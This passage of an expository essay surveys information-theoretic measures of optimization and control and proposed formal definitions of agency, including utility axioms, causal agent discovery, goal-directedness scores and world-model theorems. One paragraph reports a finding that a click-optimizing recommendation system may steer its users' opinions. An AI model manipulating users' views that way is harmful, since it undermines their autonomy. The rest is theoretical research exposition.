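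Scott Garrabrant proposed giving up condition 6. His score is the smallest disturbance to the default distribution that would have done at least as well:

min D(d‖r), over all distributions r whose expected utility is at least that of a.

An action that disturbs the world a lot without improving it scores zero. A symmetric rule gives negative scores to actions that make things worse.

| Score | Same after doubling utilities | Zero if expected utility is unchanged | Rises with expected utility | Averages over random choices |
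|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's | yes | no | no | yes |
| Bits saved in Wentworth's code | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Standard deviations gained | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Garrabrant's | yes | yes | yes | no |

Relative entropy is one possible measure of disturbance, and the order of its arguments matters. A robot that tidies the room 99% of the time scores 6.63 bits by Garrabrant's formula, and one that always tidies it scores infinity. With the arguments reversed, as D(r‖d), the scores are 10.81 and 11 bits.

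A 1938 theorem by Harald Cramér gives the reversed version an exact meaning. If the default process runs n times, the probability that its average utility is at least as high as the action's falls roughly as 2^(−nD), where D is the smallest value of D(r‖d). The theorem therefore connects relative entropy to a probability that is defined without it. But like Yudkowsky's score, the reversed version measures how rarely the default process would do as well, so it depends on the same choice of default and doesn't limit what better processes can achieve.

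### What a bit of information is worth to a controller

A theorem in control theory limits what any controller of a given system can achieve. Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd first stated it in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000) and gave a fuller account in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (2004).

A system starts in a random state X. A controller chooses an action C, and the system moves to a new state X′. A blind controller chooses its action independently of X, while a sighted one has some information about X. The controller's aim is to reduce the system's entropy, so that the final state is more predictable than the initial one. The theorem states that

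H(X) − H(X′) ≤ B + I(X;C),

where B is the largest reduction that any blind controller can achieve from any distribution of initial states. Each bit of information about the system is therefore worth at most one bit of extra reduction.

The proof treats a sighted controller as a collection of blind ones. Once the action c is fixed, the controller does what a blind one would do to a system whose initial states have the probabilities p(x|c). It can reduce that entropy by at most B, so H(X′|c) ≥ H(X|c) − B. Averaging over the actions gives H(X′|C) ≥ H(X|C) − B. Knowing C can't increase the average uncertainty about X′, so H(X′) is at least as large as H(X′|C). Subtracting from H(X) gives

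H(X) − H(X′) ≤ H(X) − H(X|C) + B = I(X;C) + B.

Touchette and Lloyd illustrate the bound with a controller that can flip a binary digit or leave it alone. A blind controller can't make the digit more predictable, so B is zero. A sighted one reads the digit and flips it if the reading is 1, which leaves a 0 whenever the reading is correct. They also study a controller that measures a continuous quantity with random noise and subtracts some fraction of the reading. Here are some results for both, with noise as strong as the signal in the last two rows:

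| System and controller | Information (bits) | Entropy reduction (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Fair digit, perfect sensor | 1 | 1 |
| Fair digit, sensor wrong 1% of the time | 0.919 | 0.919 |
| 1%-heads coin, sensor wrong 1% of the time | 0.06 | 0 |
| Continuous quantity, subtracting the whole reading | 0.5 | 0 |
| Continuous quantity, subtracting half the reading | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The bound is exact in three of these cases. In the others, the controller has information but uses it badly or can't turn it into a reduction.

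The gap can also be large. Suppose the system is a random string of five binary digits, and the controller must guess it. A correct guess resets the string to 00000, and a wrong one leaves it unchanged. A controller that sees the first four digits and always guesses 1 for the last reduces the entropy from 5 bits to 2.83. A blind controller can reduce the entropy by at most 1 bit, which it does when the string is equally likely to start as 00000 or 11111. The theorem therefore implies only that a controller that reduces the entropy by 2.17 bits has at least 1.17 bits of information, while this one has 4.

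The theorem is a complete converse because it applies to every controller, but it has no general achievability result to match. Touchette and Lloyd give a condition for equality when every action changes entropy by the same amount, but they don't show that controllers can approach the bound for every system, as codes can approach capacity for every memoryless channel. The task also uses entropy to define success, which the operational test doesn't allow. The source-coding theorem provides a partial fix, which is to measure success by how many binary digits it takes to record the final states of many identical systems.

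Delvenne and Sandberg extended the analysis to convex cost functions, according to *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021). *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) reports similar results for physical entropy when a controller acts repeatedly.

A more serious difficulty is that a bad outcome can also have low entropy. Suppose it rains on half of all days, and a person succeeds by going out with an umbrella when it rains and without one when it doesn't. The weather has 1 bit of entropy. Someone who succeeds 99% of the time reduces this to 0.081 bits, the entropy of success or failure. Someone who always stays at home reduces it to zero, because failure is certain. The best reduction possible without observing the weather is therefore 1 bit, so the theorem doesn't show that the successful person knows anything about the weather.

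Replacing entropy with expected utility doesn't help if the blind controller may still start from any distribution. In its best case, the system starts in the most favorable state for some fixed action; for example, a lock's password happens to be the controller's guess. No sighted controller can gain more than that, so the information term adds nothing to the bound.

A 2026 theorem avoids both problems by using relative entropy to measure how far the outcomes are from a goal distribution. It compares the controller with the best controller that faces the same environment without the extra information. The improvement can't exceed the mutual information plus a correction term, so the bound does show that the person with the umbrella knows something about the weather, although the correction keeps the bound from being an exact limit.

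For this errand, Fano's inequality gives the exact limit. If the person is suitably equipped 99% of the time, an observer who sees only their actions can guess the weather with at most a 1% chance of error. The remaining uncertainty is then at most 0.081 bits, so the actions must carry at least 0.919 bits of information about the weather. A forecast that is wrong 1% of the time, whether or not it rains, provides exactly that much. This limit passes the operational test, but it measures the knowledge the errand requires, not the strength of optimization. In a place where it rains every day, a person who always takes an umbrella succeeds every time without any information about the weather.

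## Proposed definitions of agency

Success alone doesn't show that a system is pursuing anything. Someone who takes an umbrella everywhere stays dry in a place where it always rains, and a rock of the right size can block a pipe as well as a valve does. Definitions of agency are meant to distinguish such cases from systems that act for the sake of a result. For each definition, we can ask what task it sets a limit on, and whether there are proofs that the limit can be reached and that no system can do better.

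### Consistent preferences

Economists usually model an agent as something that maximizes expected utility. The standard argument for this is a theorem that John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It concerns a person who compares gambles, and it has four axioms:

1. Completeness: of any two gambles, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
2. Transitivity: someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
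3. Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
4. Independence: if A is better than B, then a coin flip between A and C is better than a coin flip between B and C, and the same goes for any other odds.

The theorem states that such a person ranks all gambles by the expected value of some utility function, which is unique apart from its zero and its unit.

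The proof turns every gamble into a chance of the best outcome. It assigns the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. If B is as good as a 70% chance of the best outcome and a 30% chance of the worst, its utility is 0.7. Independence lets the person swap B for that gamble wherever B appears. An even chance of B or the worst outcome is therefore as good as a 35% chance of the best one, and 0.35 is also its expected utility.

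The utility theorem closely resembles Shannon's axiomatic derivation of entropy. Independence plays the same role as the splitting rule, because it lets a two-stage gamble count as a single one, and neither theorem fixes the unit of measurement. The utility theorem also sets no limit on what anyone can achieve, and a person can violate independence without failing at any task specified in the theorem.

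The theorem also doesn't show that the person knows anything about the world. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models* that one may be able to assign beliefs and a utility function even to a system that picks its actions at random. They add that current AI agents don't satisfy the rationality axioms.

In money-pump arguments, the task is to avoid guaranteed losses. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay a penny for each improvement. A dealer can swap their C for B, then B for A, then A for C. The person then has C again but has lost three pennies.

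One objection is that a person who foresees the whole sequence can refuse the first swap. John Wentworth raised another in the AXRP podcast interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*. Nobody can extract free money from an ideal financial market, yet it doesn't maximize expected utility, because the prices at which it will trade depend on how its wealth came to be divided.

For example, suppose a market has two traders, Ann and Bob, who together hold 150 Apple shares and 150 Google shares. Ann keeps two thirds of her wealth in Apple and the rest in Google, while Bob does the opposite. If they are equally rich, one Apple share trades for one Google share. If earlier trades left Ann with 80% of the wealth, one Apple share trades for 1.5 Google shares. No single utility function of the market's total holdings can give both prices. But nobody can money-pump this market, because each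 trader accepts only trades that leave them no worse off, and the two have already made every exchange that would benefit them both.

Maximizing expected utility is one way to avoid a guaranteed loss, but not the only way, so the theorem leaves out some systems that also avoid it. Wentworth concludes that theorists should revise the mathematics of ideal agents when real systems don't fit it.

### Adapting to a changed world

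*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would act differently if its actions affected the world differently. A rock in a pipe is not an agent by this definition, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

The paper illustrates the definition with a mouse on a row of three icy squares. The mouse starts in the middle and chooses left or right. It reaches the intended square 75% of the time and otherwise slides the opposite way. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, so going right finds it with probability 70% and going left with probability 30%. If experimenters put the cheese on the left 90% of the time and let the mouse learn this, it switches to going left. It also switches if they alter the ice so that most moves go the wrong way.

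Further experiments separate what the mouse wants from its means of getting it. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it finds cheese, the mouse stops adapting to changes in the ice, which shows that it cared about its position only as a means of getting cheese.

The definition classifies some familiar systems in unexpected ways. A thermostat isn't an agent, because it would behave the same way if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. The thermostat and its designers together are an agent, because the designers would have built it differently for that heater. Similarly, a trained AI system generally isn't an agent, but the training process is.

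Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure correctly identifies every decision and goal, and the agent each belongs to. The proof requires that agents respond optimally to every change and break ties in a fixed way, that only decisions adapt this way, and that experimenters can make any change they need. It also requires that no two agents share a goal. If a robot and a human share one, the procedure reports a single agent.

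This is a guarantee about a task, but it doesn't justify the definition the way Shannon's theorems justify his. The proof starts from a model that already contains agents with goals and shows that the procedure finds them. The answer also depends on which variables the modeller includes. For example, if the model leaves out the cheese, the mouse's position becomes its goal.

The definition still has useful consequences. Earlier researchers had proposed a recommendation system that maximizes predicted clicks instead of real ones, and judged that it would have no incentive to manipulate its users' opinions. Kenton and colleagues showed that this depends on where the predictions come from. If they come from a model trained on past users, a change in how people react to content would change what the system recommends, so the system may be steering its users' opinions.

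### Behavior that a goal predicts

A yes-or-no definition of agency leaves out how strongly a system pursues its goal. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) measure this by how well the goal predicts the system's behavior. They took the idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that we may ascribe goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it.

The prediction has to allow for imperfect agents. For each level of success that a system could reach, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random behavior that reaches it, following Jaynes's principle of maximum entropy. When there is one decision to make, this gives each option d in situation s the probability

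q(d|s) ∝ exp(β × expected utility of d in s),

where β expresses how reliably the system picks better options. Maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG, is the advantage of the best such prediction over a blind guess among m options:

MEG = max E[Σ (log q(d|s) − log(1/m))].

The sum is over all the system's decisions, the average is over its actual behavior, and the maximum is over the levels of success. Doubling the utilities doesn't change the result, because halving β then gives the same prediction.

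In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right, with equal probability, and moves toward it 80% of the time. Finding the cheese is worth 1 and missing it −1. The best prediction has β = ln 2, which gives the right move a probability of 2/(2 + ½) = 0.8. In natural logarithms, the prediction scores −0.50 on average and a blind guess scores −0.69, so MEG is 0.19, or 0.28 bits. Other mice compare as follows:

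| Mouse | Finds the cheese | MEG (bits) | Information its moves carry about the cheese (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always moves toward the cheese | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| Moves toward it 80% of the time | 80% | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Moves away from it 80% of the time | 20% | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Always moves left | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Always moves right, and the cheese is always there | 100% | 1 | 0 |

For the second mouse, MEG is the exponent, per trial, in the probability of doing as well by luck. A randomly moving mouse would find the cheese in at least 80% of n trials with a probability that falls roughly as 2^(−0.28n), and no other exponent is correct. MEG therefore passes the operational test for a narrow question about luck. Like the optimization measures, it reflects how rarely a default process would do as well, but the default is now a random choice among the listed options.

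The last mouse shows why this isn't enough to define agency. It gets the highest possible score, but it may be no more of an agent than the rock. Only moving the cheese would reveal whether the mouse adapts. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that MEG describes behavior under the conditions observed, and suggest that experiments like those of Kenton and colleagues might distinguish true goals from spurious ones.

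They tested the measure in CliffWorld, a simulated grid of 4 by 10 squares in which an agent crosses from one corner to another while wind pushes it toward a cliff. MEG fell toward zero as they replaced more of a good agent's moves with random ones. MEG for the true goal also fell when they made the task easier by enlarging the target from one square to as many as four, because more ways of behaving then succeeded. But when the algorithm could look for any goal that fitted the behavior, the score stayed high, because the agent always headed for the nearest target squares, as if reaching those were its only goal.

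The choice of goal needs limits because any system that never acts at random gets the maximum score if its goal can simply be to do whatever it does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore measure goals over other variables, such as the agent's position, and warn that a low score may mean only that the researchers chose the wrong variables.

### What a capable agent must know

Richens and colleagues ask what information a system needs to succeed at many different goals. Their theorem is closer to Shannon's method than any other work on agency discussed here.

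The theorem concerns an environment with finitely many states and at least two actions. The agent always sees the current state, can get from any state to any other, and doesn't choose at random. The probabilities that connect actions to results never change. Each goal the agent receives is a sequence of steps, such as "reach the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher", or a choice between several such sequences. The number of steps in the longest sequence is the goal's depth. For every goal of depth n or less, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible.

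Let P be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain result. The theorem states that anyone who can give the agent goals and watch its actions can work out an estimate P̂ with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The estimates for all states and actions together form a world model, which is enough to simulate the environment.

To see how the extraction works, suppose an observer doesn't know the probability that pulling a lever opens a gate. The observer asks the agent to press either a red or a green button and then pull the lever 100 times. If the agent pressed red, it succeeds if the gate opens at most r times. If it pressed green, it succeeds if the gate opens more than r times. The observer can infer from the agent's choice of button which result is more likely.

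If the true probability is 30%, green is the better choice for r = 29, with a 54% chance of success, and red is better for r = 30, with a 55% chance. The observer can find where the agent switches from green to red by raising r from zero, without pulling the lever or looking inside the agent. Even an agent whose success rate may be up to a fifth below the best possible must switch at 29, 30 or 31.

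For this gate, the general formula gives the following limits on the error, in percentage points:

| Depth of goals | Agent as successful as possible | At least half as successful | At least a tenth as successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 20.5 | 29.0 | 64.8 |
| 101 | 6.5 | 9.2 | 20.5 |
| 10,001 | 0.65 | 0.92 | 2.05 |

Even an agent that often fails must know the world accurately if its goals take enough steps to reach. But Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent cares only about the immediate result of its next action, its behavior need not reveal anything about the probabilities of the outcomes of its actions, even if it always chooses perfectly.

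They also tested the method on agents that broke the assumptions. In a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, every agent they trained failed completely at some goals. The extracted models were still accurate on average, and the error shrank as goal depth increased, at about the rate the theorem predicts.

People often cite the good regulator theorem of 1970 as proof that every good controller contains a model of what it controls. Richens and colleagues object that it shows only that a certain kind of controller doesn't act at random, which is true even of a controller that does the same thing in every state.

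Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removed two of the theorem's assumptions. It still holds for agents that act partly at random, if δ is below one half, and for agents that can't fully see their environment. Cifuentes finds the second result somewhat counterintuitive. An agent can qualify even if it can't tell any state from any other. It only needs to calculate which result is more likely, pick the right button, and then wander at random until it has reached the lever often enough.

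This works because the agent has unlimited time. Cifuentes notes that a penalty for slowness might make the result false. If the goals referred to the agent's observations instead of the true states, an agent that sees nothing could be optimal without knowing the probabilities.

This result satisfies much of the operational test. The task is to achieve goals, and it is stated without any information measure. The theorem is a converse, since no agent can be this competent without the knowledge. An agent that knows every probability exactly can also, in principle, calculate the best behavior for any of these goals, so exact knowledge is both necessary and sufficient for perfect competence at every depth.

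Cifuentes proved that, for imperfect agents that don't act at random and have δ below one half, the error must shrink roughly as (log n)/n, faster than the original 1/√n. Such agents must therefore know more than the first bound required. Neither paper proves what model accuracy is sufficient for an imperfect agent to achieve a given failure rate.

Even an exact version would measure knowledge rather than agency. The theorem assumes a system that accepts goals and pursues them, so it can't help decide which systems do. It also doesn't apply to a chess program that only tries to win. As Richens and colleagues point out, the theorem shows that the agent's behavior encodes a world model, but it doesn't show that the agent uses that model to plan.

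*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which describes a language model trained to simulate the environments where AI agents work, cites the theorem as proof that general-purpose agents need world models. That is a fair summary, but the theorem doesn't imply that a separate simulator would improve an agent, since a capable agent's behavior already contains the information.

### Proposals from 2026

Kapelko (2026), in *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments*, measures agency as the distance between a system's objective and that of an ideal agent. The ideal objective is a weighted sum of terms for curiosity, for empowerment and for any separate goals that parts of the system have acquired. The distance ignores any difference between the objectives that doesn't affect behavior. Kapelko concedes that the definition rests on "rather weak formal grounds." It doesn't fix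 the weights, so two researchers can get different distances for the same system, and there is no task they could use to decide which distance is right.

One ingredient, empowerment, does have a coding theorem. It is the largest mutual information between a system's possible actions and its later state, which makes it a channel capacity. For the mouse on the ice, which slides the wrong way a quarter of the time, empowerment is 0.19 bits. That is the highest rate at which the mouse could reliably signal to someone who sees only where it ends up, if it started from the middle each time. Empowerment measures the influence available to a system, not how the system uses it, so it is the same whether the mouse looks for cheese, avoids it or ignores it.

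*A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence* (2026) proposes "bi-predictability", the mutual information between the outcome and the observation-action pair, divided by the sum of the entropies of the observation, action and outcome. A month later, *The Informational Cost of Agency* (2026) divided by their joint entropy instead. Take a controller that sees a fair binary digit and can flip it. If it flips at random, the first formula gives 1/3 and the second gives 1/2. If it flips only the 1s, the outcome is always 0, so the mutual information is zero and both formulas give zero. A perfect controller therefore scores lower than a random one. *The Informational Cost of Agency* predicts that responsive action will lower the score, and its title refers to that reduction, but this means the score alone can't measure agency.

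*From Prediction to Self* (2026) proposes "agency gain", which approximates a conditional mutual information under certain statistical assumptions. The paper recommends this measure partly because it is easier to compute than empowerment and separates a system's own effects from the rest of the world. These are convenient properties, like those on a list of axioms.

Qian (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Value*, follows Shannon more deliberately. Qian defines value as the rate at which an agent turns a resource into progress toward its goal, leaving out morality, price and psychology. The theory assumes that returns diminish, that separate contributions add up, and that the unit of the resource doesn't matter. These three axioms lead to a logarithmic formula. Qian then derives a "coding theorem of value" and describes it as generalized Kelly betting. An agent that reinvests its gains replaces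 the gambler, and its observations of the world replace the tips, so mutual information again limits the extra growth.

The theorem passes the operational test for the same reason as Kelly's result, and it has the same limits. It doesn't apply to someone who wants to finish one house, because that person isn't multiplying a stake. Qian places goals with a threshold outside the theory.

Extending the theorem to groups proved harder. In early versions of the paper, Qian claimed that the growth rates of several agents can't add up to more than the information they have jointly. An outside reviewer found a counterexample in which two gamblers with perfect private wires each double their money on every evenly matched game. Their growth rates add up to two doublings per game, although each game's result carries only one bit. Qian withdrew the claim and kept a version for agents that pool their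 money and information, and so count as one gambler.

Qian also tested language models on several kinds of task. In the first set of tests, which covered 30 combinations of model and subject, the information in a model's answers had a rank correlation of 0.977 with its capability. This supports using mutual information to predict how well a model would bet, but it is weaker evidence that growth under reinvestment is what people mean by value.

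### One quantity or several

All these proposals assume that there is something definite to measure. *We are confused about agency*, an online essay about the culture of this research, questions whether a single elegant theory of agency exists. It compares agency with biological life. Living things share principles, such as evolution, and limits, such as those from thermodynamics, but they have many different mechanisms. According to the essay, expected utility works well for ideal agents, but agents with limited computing power may need different theories for different aspects of their behavior.

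A commenter replied that flaws in an existing theory usually mean that a better one can be found. Another argued that a correct theory of limited agents should become the theory of ideal agents as the limits disappear. The author answered that this describes what a clean theory would look like but doesn't show that one exists. A third commenter pointed out that biologists before Darwin also knew many facts and shared many concepts, without suspecting what they lacked.

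Wentworth trusts concepts mainly because of their proved relationships with one another, and he expects agency, optimization and world models to become clear together, as force, mass and acceleration did. In the AXRP interview he also said that one sign of a wrongly chosen concept is that its theorems assume a lot and prove little. By this standard, the world-model theorem does well, since it draws a strong conclusion from competence alone in a simple class of environments. The correctness proof for discovering agents does worse, because it has to assume that agents respond optimally to every change.

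Information theory supports the case for having several theorems about agency. It has different limits for compression, reliable transmission and error-free transmission, and nobody has to decide which one is the true amount of information. Entropy and capacity became more than two separate results because engineers could compare them in a common unit. Nobody has shown that the knowledge an agent needs, its influence and the predictability of its goals are related in this way.

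The task must also match the question. To find out how much an agent has to know, one could look for the least accurate world model that still allows a given failure rate at a given depth, and prove that some planner succeeds with it. That would complete the work of Richens and Cifuentes, but it wouldn't distinguish an agent from a rock. Doing so would require a detection task. An experimenter would change how a system's actions affect the world and decide from its behavior whether it adapts. The limit would be the smallest number of trials that keeps the rate of wrong verdicts below a chosen level. The theorem by Kenton and colleagues doesn't supply this number because it takes the results of unlimited trials as given.
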